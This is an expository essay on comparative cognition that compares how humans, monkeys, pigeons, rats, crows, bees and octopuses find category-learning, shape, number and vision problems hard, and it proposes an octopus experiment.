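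José Hernández-Orallo used Kt to set the difficulty of the items in his *C-test*, which asks the subject to continue a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards from a and one that moves forwards from a two letters at a time, so the next letter is g.

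Dowe and Hernández-Orallo stress that the difficulty of these items comes from a definition, whereas other tests base it on how a particular population scored. In comparisons between minds, a scale built from human scores would treat whatever people find hard as hard in itself.

Kt still depends on the reference computer. Switching computers can change the value by up to a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long patterns but can be larger than the differences between short ones. Kt is therefore a poor way to rank Shepard's six types, since each is a list of eight As and Bs that fits in eight bits. Kt also leaves out the work of reading the signals. An animal that doesn't know the alphabet would need the same series in another form, perhaps as a ring of 26 lights, and the form might make some series easier to follow than others.

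### What a learner that goes by similarity would find hard

Rule length and Kt do not depend on how a particular learner works. Another approach is to describe a mechanism exactly and work out which problems should be hard for it.

A learner could remember all eight objects and their groups, and classify each object by its overall similarity to the remembered ones. An object's similarity to itself is 1, and its similarity to an object that differs in one, two or three features is *s*, *s*² or *s*³, where *s* is a number between 0 and 1. The learner's chance of choosing a group is the object's total similarity to that group's members divided by its total similarity to all eight objects. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) describes this standard formula.

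In type II, every object's group contains the object itself and three others, which differ from it in one, two and three features respectively. The object's total similarity to its group is 1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³.

In type IV, the large black square differs from each other member of its group in only one feature, so its total is 1 + 3*s*. The small black square differs from one member in one feature and from the other two in two features, so its total is 1 + *s* + 2*s*². The remaining two members have the same total as the small black square, and group B is a mirror image of group A.

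An object's similarity to both groups combined is the same in every type, so a higher total for its own group always means a better chance of choosing correctly. Even the small black square's total in type IV exceeds the type II total by *s*² − *s*³, which is always positive. Every object in type IV therefore has a higher total than any object in type II, so a learner that relies on similarity alone should find type II harder.

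The same calculation works for the other types. The last column of this table gives the average chance of choosing the right group when *s* is ½. Other values of *s* change the percentages but not their order.

| Type | Students' average errors | Feldman's rule length | Corrected rule length | Chance of being right by similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| II | 13 | 4 | 4 | 56% |
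| III | 24 | 6 | 4 | 61% |
| IV | 26 | 6 | 5 | 63% |
| V | 30 | 6 | 6 | 57% |
| VI | 57 | 10 | 10 | 52% |

The students found type II easier than type IV, so they weren't relying on similarity alone. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn which features to attend to. Someone who ignores size in type II has only four kinds of object to remember instead of eight. In type IV all three features matter, so they can't ignore any of them. When researchers add learned attention to a similarity model, the model reproduces the human order of difficulty.

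### When the interface changes the order

If attention is the explanation, type II should lose its advantage when people can't pick out one feature and ignore the rest. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested this by replacing the shapes with eight colours that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. Most people see a colour as a whole and find it hard to attend to its brightness alone. From easiest to hardest, the order for the 288 students was I, IV, III, V, II, VI, which matches the last column of the table, although the difference between V and II could have been chance.

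This is good evidence for the attention account. It also shows that the interface can change the pattern of difficulty, since the abstract problems and the species were the same. If pigeons found type II harder than type IV with black and white shapes, they might be unable to learn what to attend to, or they might see those shapes as people see colours. The experimenter would need to check that the birds can learn a type I problem based on each feature alone, and about equally fast. It also helps to vary which physical feature plays which part in the problem, as Nosofsky and colleagues did at random for each student.

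A poor interface can widen the gaps in difficulty between problems without reversing them. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, gave the six types of category-learning problem to 228 people over the internet. These people learned type I about as fast as students in the laboratory, but took nearly twice as long to learn most of the others. Paying them more made little difference. Some had thought that the rule changed between blocks of trials. When Crump and colleagues made new volunteers pass a quiz on the instructions and switched to shapes like those in the original experiment, the results moved closer to the laboratory's. A pigeon that has done a lot of reversal learning might also reasonably expect the rule to change, and nobody can give it such a quiz.

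Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, review the many repetitions of the experiment and conclude that type I is reliably the easiest and type VI the hardest, but that stimuli and instructions can change the order of the types in between. Their own students, who learned to classify rocket ships that differed in their wings, stripe and booster, did much worse on types II, V and VI than Nosofsky and colleagues' students. Morgan and Johansen think that the classic shapes are unusually easy to turn into short verbal rules, which is a concern when the subjects are monkeys or pigeons. The comparison between types II and IV, which is the most informative about attention, is also one of the least stable.

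### Looking for characteristic mistakes

Comparing types II and IV is an example of *signature testing*, which means looking for the errors, biases and limits that a particular mental process should produce. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend this method in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* because right answers, like those of Clever Hans, don't reveal which of several mental processes produced them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give an extreme case, a very small computer program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests, though nobody would suppose that it reasoned as people do.

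A signature is useful only if one mechanism predicts it and its rivals don't. Nosofsky and colleagues found that students learning type IV made fewer errors on the most typical member of each group, the large black square and the small white triangle, than on the others. A similarity learner should do this too, but every model they tested predicted it, so it couldn't show which model was right.

In some studies of how animals judge odds, an animal sees two jars of mixed tokens, some of which bring a reward. An experimenter takes one token from each jar without showing which kind it is, and the animal chooses between them. Bastos and Taylor report that capuchin monkeys seem to avoid whichever jar has more unrewarded tokens, while great apes compare proportions. These strategies lead to different choices if one jar has 40 rewarded and 20 unrewarded tokens and the other has 5 rewarded and 10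 unrewarded. The first jar is the better bet because two-thirds of its tokens are rewarded, but an animal that avoids unrewarded tokens will choose the second. If the jars instead held 40 rewarded and 10 unrewarded tokens and 10 rewarded and 40 unrewarded, both strategies would lead to the first jar, so a correct choice wouldn't show which strategy the animal used.

In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020), kea, parrots from New Zealand, chose between jars by the proportion of good tokens in each. They also took into account a barrier inside each jar that put some tokens out of reach, and an experimenter who had shown a preference for picking good tokens. The barrier result is weaker evidence that kea use proportions, because a bird that simply avoided bad tokens could pass by ignoring the ones below the barrier.

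In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can fully solve the problem that many processes can produce the same behaviour. Mistakes are behaviour too, so defenders of a rival theory can usually adjust it to produce the same mistakes. The best defence is probably to write down both theories' predictions before the experiment. The derivation for types II and IV does this well because it holds for any value of *s*, so the prediction for a pure similarity learner can't be adjusted afterwards.

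Signature testing and difficulty patterns also require researchers to give animals problems they will partly or completely fail, because an experiment that stops once the animal passes usually records only one point on the pattern. Howard and Barron, in *Understanding the limits to animal cognition*, argue that finding the limits of animals' abilities is as important as demonstrating those abilities, but that practical difficulties and trouble with publication have discouraged researchers from doing so.

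## Do different species find the same problems hard?

People usually find type II of the six category problems easier than type IV, although a learner that relied on overall similarity would find type II harder. In type II the answer depends on two features together, as when black squares and white triangles make up one group. In *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, Smith, Minda and Washburn (2004) gave monkeys the same six problems to see whether the order of difficulty would be the same.

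Four monkeys completed more than 300,000 trials in total, moving a joystick to choose a group and earning food for each right answer. They found type I easiest and type VI hardest, as people do, but unlike people they also found type II very difficult. University at Buffalo's *Monkeys and Humans Form Categories in Strikingly Different Ways, New Research Shows* (2004) explains that the monkeys learned well when the members of a group looked alike and badly when they didn't, whereas people learned well when a short rule covered the group.

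The monkeys' trouble with type II is what we would expect of an animal that learns by similarity. The researchers suggested that a monkey may attend to only one feature at a time, which doesn't help in type II because the answer depends on colour and shape together. Alternatively, it may find it hard to put exact opposites, such as black triangles and white squares, in the same group. These two problems should produce different mistakes. A monkey attending only to colour would give the same answer to every black object and keep getting half of them wrong. A monkey misled by similarity should spread its mistakes evenly across the eight objects, because each resembles its own group to the same degree.

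Smith, Coutinho and Couchman found a less clear contrast with people when they returned to problems built like type II in *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*. Both species had substantial difficulty and kept making errors. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016) report in *Categorization* that the macaques were right only about 75% of the time after thousands of trials and sat through 15,000 timeouts of 20 seconds, or more than 80 hours of waiting. People's ease with type II seems to depend on the materials, as it did for the students who had to sort rocket ships, so type II is weak evidence of a difference between monkeys and people.

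Agreement is firmer about exceptions. Suppose most members of a group look alike, but one or two look as if they belong to the other group. Smith and Zakrzewski's review describes an experiment in which humans and pigeons both began by putting the exceptions in the wrong group, and both eventually learned them. In another experiment, macaques also began by putting the exceptions in the wrong group. One of them had not learned the four exceptions after meeting them about 15,000 times over 60,000 trials, though two of the three macaques eventually did. Pigeons, macaques and people all seem to start by assuming that things in a group look alike.

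### Attending to one feature or to two

If monkeys failed at type II because they couldn't ignore the irrelevant feature, they should also struggle with problems that require only ignoring something. Two tasks with striped discs test this more directly than the six types do.

The discs vary in the width and tilt of their stripes. In the one-feature task, width alone decides the group. In the two-feature task, the subject has to combine width and tilt. If you plot the discs on a graph, with width on the horizontal axis and tilt on the vertical, a vertical line separates the two groups in the one-feature task. Rotating the points by 45 degrees gives the two-feature task. The groups are the same size and the same distance apart in both, so a learner that compared whole discs should find the tasks equally hard, as long as it noticed width and tilt about equally well. A learner that can attend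 to width and ignore tilt should find the one-feature task easier.

*Implicit and Explicit Categorization* (Smith, Berg and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from four species. The humans worked for points and cash prizes and had 600 trials on each task, while the monkeys had thousands. Each pigeon did only one of the tasks and trained until it reached a set score. The pigeons' final scores therefore can't differ much, so it is more useful to compare how long they took to get there.

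| Subjects | Measure | One feature | Two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 humans | Correct in the last 100 trials | 97% | 83% |
| 6 rhesus macaques | Correct in the last 1,000 trials | 91% | 78% |
| 4 capuchin monkeys | Correct near the end of training (average) | 84% | 69% |
| 16 pigeons | Sessions needed to reach criterion | 33.2 | 32.9 |

A seventeenth pigeon never learned the one-feature task. Excluding that bird makes the pigeons look slightly better at the task than they were, but they still showed no advantage on it. Laboratories in New Zealand and the United States planned their pigeon experiments separately and got the same result, so it is unlikely to be a product of one laboratory's procedure.

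The mistakes fit this picture too. For each subject, the researchers found the line through the graph that best separated the discs it called A from those it called B. On the two-feature task, four of the six macaques used a vertical or nearly vertical line, which means they were mostly judging by width, although this earned them less food. Nine of the 60 people did the same and scored 70%, against 82% for the rest. The New Zealand pigeons almost always used a diagonal line, as the task required.

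The researchers gave a capuchin called Logan a third task, in which only tilt mattered, to check whether the monkeys found width more striking than tilt. He reached 93%, so he could attend to either feature by itself, but he did less well when he had to combine them.

Smith, Berg and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that people have two systems for learning categories. An explicit system tries out rules about single features and relies on working memory and the front of the brain. An implicit system slowly attaches responses to whole stimuli, without analysing them, and depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The implicit system would learn equally well whichever way the graph was turned, so the pigeons' results are what one would expect if they had only that system. The researchers suggest that it may be the older system, inherited by most vertebrates, to which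 primates added rules.

If they are right, the one-feature advantage doesn't require language, since macaques and capuchins have it. That undercuts part of the explanation in the 2004 press release, which attributed people's rules to explicit thought and language. People still learned much faster than monkeys, and words may help them do so.

### Do pigeons really lack something?

The best objection to this account comes from an experiment that one of its leading advocates helped to run. Qadri, Ashby and colleagues (2019, *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*) trained four pigeons on each task, using only half of the range of discs. Seven of the eight learned, again at about the same speed for both tasks (31 and 28 sessions on average). The experimenters then showed the birds discs from the other half of the range and rewarded every answer, right or wrong, so that the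 birds couldn't learn the correct answers during the test.

The three pigeons that had learned the one-feature task got 64%, 64% and 81% of the new discs right. The four that had learned the two-feature task got between 32% and 47%, which is at or below chance. People in the same kind of test do nearly perfectly on the one-feature task but, like the pigeons, fail on the two-feature task.

A learner that compared whole discs shouldn't have shown this difference. With each feature scaled from 0 to 100, the average new disc was about 55 units from the centre of its own group's training discs and about 61 from the centre of the other group's. These distances are the same in both tasks, because one task is a rotated copy of the other. The pigeons must therefore have treated width and tilt separately, at least to some extent. Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and say that ordinary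 association, working on each feature separately, can explain both the equal learning and the unequal transfer.

On that reading, pigeons can tell the features apart but don't speed up by concentrating on one. That difference is smaller than the one between having rules and not having them. Macaques look a little less like people. When another research group tested them on new discs without feedback, their scores dropped but stayed above chance.

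Maes and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the one-feature and two-feature tasks differ in how many features matter as well as in whether a simple rule exists. An associative learner that gradually paid more attention to the useful feature would get better at the one-feature task without forming a rule. So the primates' advantage is good evidence of selective attention but weaker evidence of reasoning with rules.

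It's also unclear whether pigeons are representative of birds. *Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches* (Burgering, ten Cate and Vroomen, 2018) found some signs of more analytical learning in zebra finches, using sounds. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of work on pigeons, reports that rats showed no one-feature advantage either. If that holds up, the division isn't between mammals and birds. It may be between primates and most other animals, or between species that have good reason to inspect the parts of things and species that don't. Too few species have been tested to tell which.

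### The odd shape out

Some claims about a uniquely human pattern of difficulty involve squares. In experiments from 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and his colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes, five of which were the same apart from size and rotation. People had to find the sixth, which had one corner moved. The experiments used eleven basic shapes, ranging from the square to a shape with no parallel sides, equal sides or equal angles.

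People find it much easier to spot a shape with one corner out of place when the other shapes are regular. Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, recall that errors were under 5% for squares and rectangles and over 40% for irregular shapes, although the corner was always moved by the same distance. Preschoolers showed the effect, as did Himba adults in Namibia who had had no Western schooling in geometry. Baboons that had learned the same task did not.

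The baboons found some shapes harder than others, so they weren't simply guessing. A computer model of object recognition predicted which shapes they would find harder, but the shapes' regularity did not. The model predicted people's difficulties well only when the researchers added a list of each shape's exact properties, such as right angles and parallel sides. The researchers concluded that people, unlike baboons, describe shapes to themselves in something like a language.

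*Crows recognize geometric regularity* (Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder, 2025) reports that two carrion crows succeeded where the baboons had not. The birds first learned to peck the odd one out of six images, such as a crescent among stars. No training pair contained two four-sided shapes. The experimenters then mixed in trials with five kinds of quadrilateral and altered versions of each. Guessing would give 16.7% correct. The crows got 50% and 60% right in their first ten quadrilateral trials, and 48% and 57% in their first 60.

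Over the next ten sessions, both birds did better the more regular the shape was. The trend was already present in the first half of testing, so the birds probably hadn't learned it from rewards during the test. The crows did worse on the rhombus than its regularity would suggest, and Himba adults had also made many errors on that shape.

Schmidbauer and colleagues point to two differences between their procedure and the baboons'. To advance in training, the crows had to score at least 75% correct in five consecutive sessions, while the baboons had to reach 80%, but not in consecutive sessions. More importantly, one corner of the intruder shape was moved by 75% of the average distance between corners for the crows, compared with 33% for the baboons, so the intruder was much more obvious to the crows.

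If the animals could barely see a small change, every shape would be difficult, which could hide the effect of regularity. A large change could create an advantage for regular shapes that has little to do with geometry, if moving a corner a long way alters the general look of a square more than that of a crooked shape. The obvious experiment is to give baboons the crows' shapes and crows the baboons'. Until someone does that, the crows are good evidence that an animal without language can show the effect, but the baboon results are poor evidence that monkeys can't.

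A study of touch makes even the baboons' failure look less complete. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) printed the shapes as raised lines on plastic cards. They gave 9 people blind from birth and 13 blindfolded people 25 seconds to feel each card and find the intruder. Both groups made more errors with less regular shapes, so the effect doesn't require vision, and it was stronger in the blind group.

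Adriano and colleagues then compared the blind group's errors on the eleven shapes with the errors of groups who had done the task by sight. Sighted adults' errors accounted for 54% of the variation in the blind group's errors, and baboons' errors accounted for the same share. But the baboons' errors rose only slightly from the shapes that were easy for blind people to the ones that were hard for them. The baboons therefore shared some of the human order of difficulty, but only very weakly, and asking just whether a species "has" the effect would miss this.

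The 2026 study first asked 330 people online to find the one different shape among nine. In predicting which shapes people confused, the list of exact properties had 3.6 times the weight of a standard image-recognition network. When the researchers left out shapes with familiar names, such as squares and rhombuses, the list still did better, but by much less. The study also looked for the effect in brain scans of 20 adults and 22 six-year-olds. Simple shapes produced less activity than faces, houses or tools in the areas that usually recognise objects, and more in areas that also respond to numbers.

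The study presents this as support for an extra, symbolic way of seeing in people. But larger deep-learning models of vision could also account for the later brain signals that the standard network missed. Those models have no built-in list of geometric properties, so the human pattern may not need a separate symbolic system.

### A hint that helps people and hinders rats

In most of these comparisons, the two species may not have done the same task. Meier and Reinagel (2013), in *Rats and humans differ in processing collinear visual features*, tried to avoid this problem by making the human task more like the rat task.

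The subject had to report whether a faint striped patch was present in the middle of a screen. On some trials two more patches appeared, one on each side of it. These flankers were sometimes lined up with the middle patch, as if all three were pieces of one striped bar. The seven rats licked one of three ports for water, and the four students pressed one of three buttons to hear a pleasant tone. Nobody told the students what the task was, so they had to work it out by trial and error, as the rats did.

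Every student did better when there were flankers in line with the patch than when there were none, and every rat did worse. Each student also did better with aligned flankers than with misaligned ones, while the rats did worse, so both species noticed the alignment. This second difference was clear in six of the seven rats but only two of the four students.

The two versions didn't match exactly. The students were so good at the rats' version that the experimenters had to make the patch fainter and show it for only a tenth of a second, while the rats could look for as long as they liked. Flankers might help any animal when the patch is faint and the flankers are strong, so Meier and Reinagel tested two rats on 16 combinations of patch and flanker contrast, showing each picture for a fifth of a second. The flankers made the rats worse at the task in all 16.

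Weak appetite or a clumsy response wouldn't have made a helpful picture harmful. This is about as clear a difference between two species as the method has produced, though it concerns an early stage of vision, not reasoning.

### Turned shapes

People take longer to recognise a shape the further it is turned from the position they expect, especially when they have to tell it from its mirror image. Psychologists explain this by *mental rotation*, in which people seem to turn the image in their heads until it lines up, and a bigger turn takes longer.

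In 1982, Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius showed pigeons and people a sample shape and had them choose between the same shape and its mirror image, with the choices turned by various angles. People took longer as the angle grew, while the pigeons took about the same time at every angle.

Hollard and Delius suggested that the birds' way of life might explain this. A pigeon looks down at seeds and stones on the ground and approaches them from every side, so it has little use for a notion of "the right way up". Upright primates mostly see trees, faces and each other in one orientation. The idea is appealing, but explanations like this are easy to make up once the result is known.

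Practice might explain why pigeons recognise rotated shapes about equally fast at different angles. Laboratory pigeons see a small set of shapes thousands of times. Michael Tarr and Steven Pinker found in 1989 that people who practised with a few shapes at certain angles also came to recognise them almost equally fast at each of those angles, but slowed down again when the shapes appeared at new ones. A fair comparison would therefore test pigeons and people with similar amounts of practice on angles that neither has seen.

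In 1993, Jacques Vauclair, Joël Fagot and William Hopkins reported that baboons' response times rose with the angle of rotation, as people's do, but only when the sample shape appeared on the right side of the baboon's view, so that the left half of its brain received it first. Testing only the left side would have suggested that baboons, like pigeons, take no longer at larger angles.

### More and fewer

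Judging which of two groups has more items is probably the problem that the widest range of species find hard in the same way. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio between the two numbers. Telling 8 from 16 is about as hard as telling 4 from 8, but telling 14 from 16 is harder than telling 2 from 4, although both pairs differ by two. People who have no time to count show the same pattern.

In 2006, Jessica Cantlon and Elizabeth Brannon had monkeys and university students touch whichever of two groups on a screen had fewer shapes, with up to 30 in a group. Both species became slower and less accurate as the ratio between the two numbers approached one, and their curves were very similar. This is unusually good evidence that they find the same comparisons hard, because the task, screen and response were the same for both.

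Cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, also seem to follow the ratio. In 2016, Tsang-I Yang and Chuan-Chin Chiao let young cuttlefish choose between two groups of shrimps. The cuttlefish chose the larger group even when it was five against four, and they took longer to decide when the numbers were closer. They needed no training because they already want more shrimps. However, five shrimps also move more than four and fill more of the view, and it is hard to rule out every such cue with live prey.

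Honeybees appeared to break the rule that difficulty depends on the ratio between two numbers. In 2009 a group led by Hans Gross trained bees to match patterns with two or three items. The bees could then tell three from four without more training, but not four from six, which by ratio should be as easy as two from three. Many researchers took this to mean that bees have no general sense of quantity beyond about four.

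The limit depended on feedback in a 2019 study by Scarlett Howard and her colleagues. Bees that received only sugar water for right answers failed to learn comparisons between four and larger numbers. Bees that also got bitter quinine for wrong answers learned them all, from four against eight down to four against five. Bees may not look carefully when mistakes carry no penalty. The quinine might also have looked tinted to the bees, as it may have in other experiments, so it would be good to repeat the experiment with a punishment they can't see. Either way, the break in the bees' pattern seems to have come at least partly from the interface.

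### Which pictures are hard

All these experiments compare a few kinds of problem. Researchers can also compare species on hundreds of separate images, because an awkward angle or a busy background, for example, can make a particular photograph hard.

In 2018, Rishi Rajalingham and his colleagues gave the same task to 1,472 people online and five macaques. The subject glimpsed an image of an object and then chose which of two objects it had been. The task used 24 objects, which make 276 possible pairs, and 2,400 images. The researchers collected more than a million trials, and they also tested the best image-recognition networks of the time on the same images.

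When the researchers averaged over images, people, monkeys and networks largely agreed on which pairs of objects were easy to confuse. All three were more likely to confuse a camel with a dog than with a chair. Monkeys and people also found fairly similar individual images hard, but the networks failed on different ones, a difference that averaging had hidden.

Later networks narrowed some of that gap. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues tested 52 networks on pictures they had blurred, recoloured or otherwise distorted. The best matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets of pictures. They still made mistakes on different images from people, although networks trained on far more pictures tended to make mistakes more like people's. In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos found that image generators they had turned into classifiers made mistakes even more like people's.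 So the 2018 result, which covered only networks of that time, can't support a general claim that people and machines find different images hard.

Comparing species item by item can be useful in animal research, because two species can have the same average score, and even the same ranking of broad problems by difficulty, while failing on different items. This comparison needs many items and many trials per item, which is possible with monkeys at a touchscreen and very difficult with most other animals.

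### The missing octopus results

Nobody seems to have given octopuses a graded set of problems like the six category types or the striped discs. The closest work is from the 1950s, when Stuart Sutherland found that octopuses easily learned to tell a vertical rectangle from a horizontal one but hardly learned to tell apart two rectangles slanted in opposite directions. In 1963 Rita Rudel and Hans-Lukas Teuber found that young children also had trouble telling opposite slants apart.

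Octopuses may share this pattern of difficulty with children, or the first problem may have been easy because the octopuses preferred a moving upright rectangle before any training. That preference would not help them choose between two slanted rectangles.

Every octopus did the five levels of the L-shaped box puzzle in the same order. Each level gave practice for the next, so we can't tell from the results which level was hardest in itself. Researchers could avoid this by starting different animals on different levels, or by giving each animal only one problem.

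At the Rostock pace, one octopus would need three years for all six category types, which is longer than most octopuses live. Testing a separate group of four on each type instead would take 24 animals.

It might be better to begin with the striped discs, because octopuses can see stripes and the experiment needs only two groups, one for each task. The experimenters would first have to check that octopuses notice a change in the stripes' tilt about as readily as a change in their width, and find a screen whose polarised light doesn't give them another cue. Pigeons found the two tasks equally hard, while monkeys and people found the one-feature task easier, so either result from octopuses could be compared with an earlier one.

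## What would a shared pattern of difficulty show about how minds are built?

If octopuses learned the one-feature and two-feature disc tasks equally fast, as pigeons do, that alone wouldn't show that the two species inherited the same way of learning categories from a common ancestor. There are at least three other possible explanations. The two tasks may be equally hard for any learner, evolution may have produced similar ways of learning twice, or the training and apparatus may have produced the pattern in both species.

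### Problem, ancestor, convergence or apparatus?

If a problem's structure alone made it hard, every capable learner should find it hard. But structure can't be the only cause, because people find type II of the six category types easier than type IV with shapes and harder with colours.

Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, explain how this can happen. They measure how uncertain a learner is about an object's group when some of its features are known. With no features known, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. In type IV, knowing one feature makes the odds three to one, which leaves 0.81 bits, and knowing two leaves 0.5 bits on average. These three values add up to 2.31 bits. In type II, knowing one feature still leaves a full bit. Knowing both colour and shape removes all uncertainty, but knowing size and one of the others leaves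 a full bit.

A learner that can pick the most useful pair of features therefore gives type II a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which makes it easier than type IV. A learner that can't pick has to average over the three pairs, so its total is 1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67, which makes type II harder than type IV. Type I has the lowest total and type VI the highest on both versions of the measure, so we would learn very little about octopuses if they agreed with people only about those two types.

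Researchers can test whether species inherited a shared pattern from a common ancestor by looking at which branches of the family tree have it. Rats, like pigeons, learn the one-feature and two-feature tasks at the same rate. *Selective attention in rat visual category learning* reports that rats did equally well on new items from both tasks, and that those trained on the one-feature task didn't reliably judge by that feature alone. Rats are more closely related to monkeys than pigeons are. If the common ancestor of all three found the one-feature task easier, rats and pigeons must each have lost that advantage, but if it didn't, only the primate line had to change. One change is more likely than two, so pigeons and rats probably inherited their pattern from that ancestor.

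This argument is much weaker for octopuses. Their last common ancestor with rats and pigeons was a wormlike animal without much of a brain, so it is very unlikely to have passed on a system for sorting striped discs. It could still have passed on parts of one, such as nerve connections that grow stronger with use, and simple learning through those connections might be enough to make the two tasks equally hard. If octopuses also found the tasks equally hard, that would be evidence against a shared inherited system but not against shared inherited parts.

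The best evidence that evolution produced an ability twice is that two distant species have it and their closer relatives don't. Crows and humans both find regular four-sided shapes easier, while baboons, our much closer relatives, did not seem to. If baboons really lack the effect, crows and humans probably evolved it separately. If the baboons showed no effect only because the odd shapes were too hard to spot, all three species may have inherited it. Schmidbauer and colleagues conclude that geometric intuition has deep roots in evolution, which could be true in either case.

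An experimenter can test whether the apparatus causes the pattern by changing it for each species and checking whether the pattern remains. The familiar human order only partly remains when the task changes. Pape and colleagues cite later experiments in which people found type II easier than types III to V only when the instructions encouraged them to look for a rule or attend to particular features.

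### Would any intelligence have the same ideas?

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with cooperative aliens because facing the same problems would lead both to think in similar ways. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and he argued that a few ideas are so useful for managing them that any evolving intelligence would find them.

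One of these ideas is the object. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations. An animal that treated each scene as a whole would never see the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can recognise a rock or a rival in a new place. Goals help it decide how to spend its time, and causes help it predict which actions will change things.

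Minsky's argument about arithmetic came from an experiment. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing Turing machines, starting with the simplest, and ran the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any search that starts with simple processes will come across counting long before it finds anything similar but different. He also argued that arithmetic has no near variants. If you leave out the number 4 and make 2 + 2 equal 5, you have to change all the other numbers to match, and you end up with ordinary arithmetic under new names.

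Minsky called his arguments very weak. He thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, and that they must fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variants. He also warned that we are bad at judging which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy only because the brain has complex machinery for it.

Animals' sense of number is a problem for Minsky's argument. When monkeys or cuttlefish compare two quantities, the difficulty depends on the ratio between the quantities. This ability resembles arithmetic but isn't the same, and it seems to be common among animals. Minsky might reply that he meant only minds able to build spaceships, and that people, who can build them, can both estimate and count exactly. But then his argument would tell us little about octopuses.

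Another reply is that bodies and needs shape ideas too. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) respond to the newer idea that brains and artificial neural networks converge on one best way of representing the world as they improve. They argue that two systems agree only where their senses, bodies, goals and resources overlap. Nearly every animal may represent solid obstacles in some way, because sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal them. But a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not see the world as a person does. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues also note that most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs people took, often using labels people chose, so the match with human brains may come from the training.

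If there is one best way to represent the world, differences between species should look like scattered errors, but if representation depends on bodies and needs, the differences should be consistent and fit each species' way of life. Rats consistently did worse with the flanking stripes that helped people. That doesn't look like scattered error, though it doesn't show that the difference fits the rats' way of life.

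In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram separates computing power from human-like thought. He says that the weather does sophisticated computations, but we can't obviously attribute purposes to it. Minsky would not have called a storm intelligent, because it doesn't seem to solve the kinds of problems that need intelligence. Minsky's use of "intelligent" is more helpful here, since only something trying to solve a problem can find it hard.

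### Six problems for an octopus

An experiment that gave octopuses the six category types would have to distinguish at least three kinds of learner. A *similarity learner* classifies an object by its overall resemblance to the objects it remembers. A *rule learner* looks for a short rule. A *pure memoriser* learns the answer for each of the eight objects separately and gets no help from resemblance.

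The table shows the errors each learner should make. The similarity learner's percentages are its average errors when *s*, the similarity between objects that differ in one feature, is ½. The rule learner's percentages come from Rational Rules, a computer model that prefers short rules but allows for exceptions, as reported in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024). The two sets of percentages measure errors differently, so only the order within each column matters.

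| Problem | Similarity learner | Rule learner | Pure memoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Easiest (33%) | Easiest (0%) | Same as the others |
| Type II | Fifth (44%) | Second (17%) | Same as the others |
| Type III | Third (39%) | Tied for third (24%) | Same as the others |
| Type IV | Second (37%) | Tied for third (24%) | Same as the others |
| Type V | Fourth (43%) | About the same as III and IV (25%) | Same as the others |
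| Type VI | Hardest (48%) | Hardest (48%) | Same as the others |
| New object in type II | Wrong slightly more often than right | Usually right | Guesses |

For the last row, the experimenter leaves the large black square out of training and shows it only at the end. A rule learner should put it in A, having worked out that black squares and white triangles belong there. A similarity learner should lean towards B, because two of the trained objects in B differ from the new object in a single feature, and only one in A does. If the experimenter shows the other three members of A more often, so that both answers are equally common, the similarity learner will be right about 44% of the time when *s* is ½, and less than half the time for any other *s* between 0 and 1.

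It would take hundreds of test trials with an octopus to distinguish 44% from guessing, so this test can identify a rule learner but cannot easily separate the other two. The order of difficulty can separate them, because only the memoriser finds type I as hard as type VI.

In *Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches*, zebra finches learned to sort speech sounds by a rule that, like type II, depended on two features together. They scored 86% on the sounds they had trained with but only about 55% on new ones, while humans showed no such gap.

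Several results from octopuses would leave the question open. If type I were easiest, type VI hardest and the rest too close to separate, the octopuses could be learning by similarity or by rules. If type II were harder than type IV, similarity would be the obvious explanation, though a rule learner that couldn't separate shape from colour might produce the same result. Even in the Rational Rules model, type II is harder than type III when the settings allow for many exceptions. If all six types were equally hard, the octopuses might be memorising, or the interface might be so poor that they were near chance on everything.

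Finding that an octopus learned type II more easily than type IV would be more informative, since neither a pure similarity learner nor a pure memoriser should show that pattern. The experimenter would still have to rule out the possibility that the octopus already preferred some of the shapes.

Averages could also mislead. Pape and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people learned type II very quickly and others quite slowly, so the average depended on how many of each took part. With four octopuses per problem, one unusual animal could change the order of difficulty.

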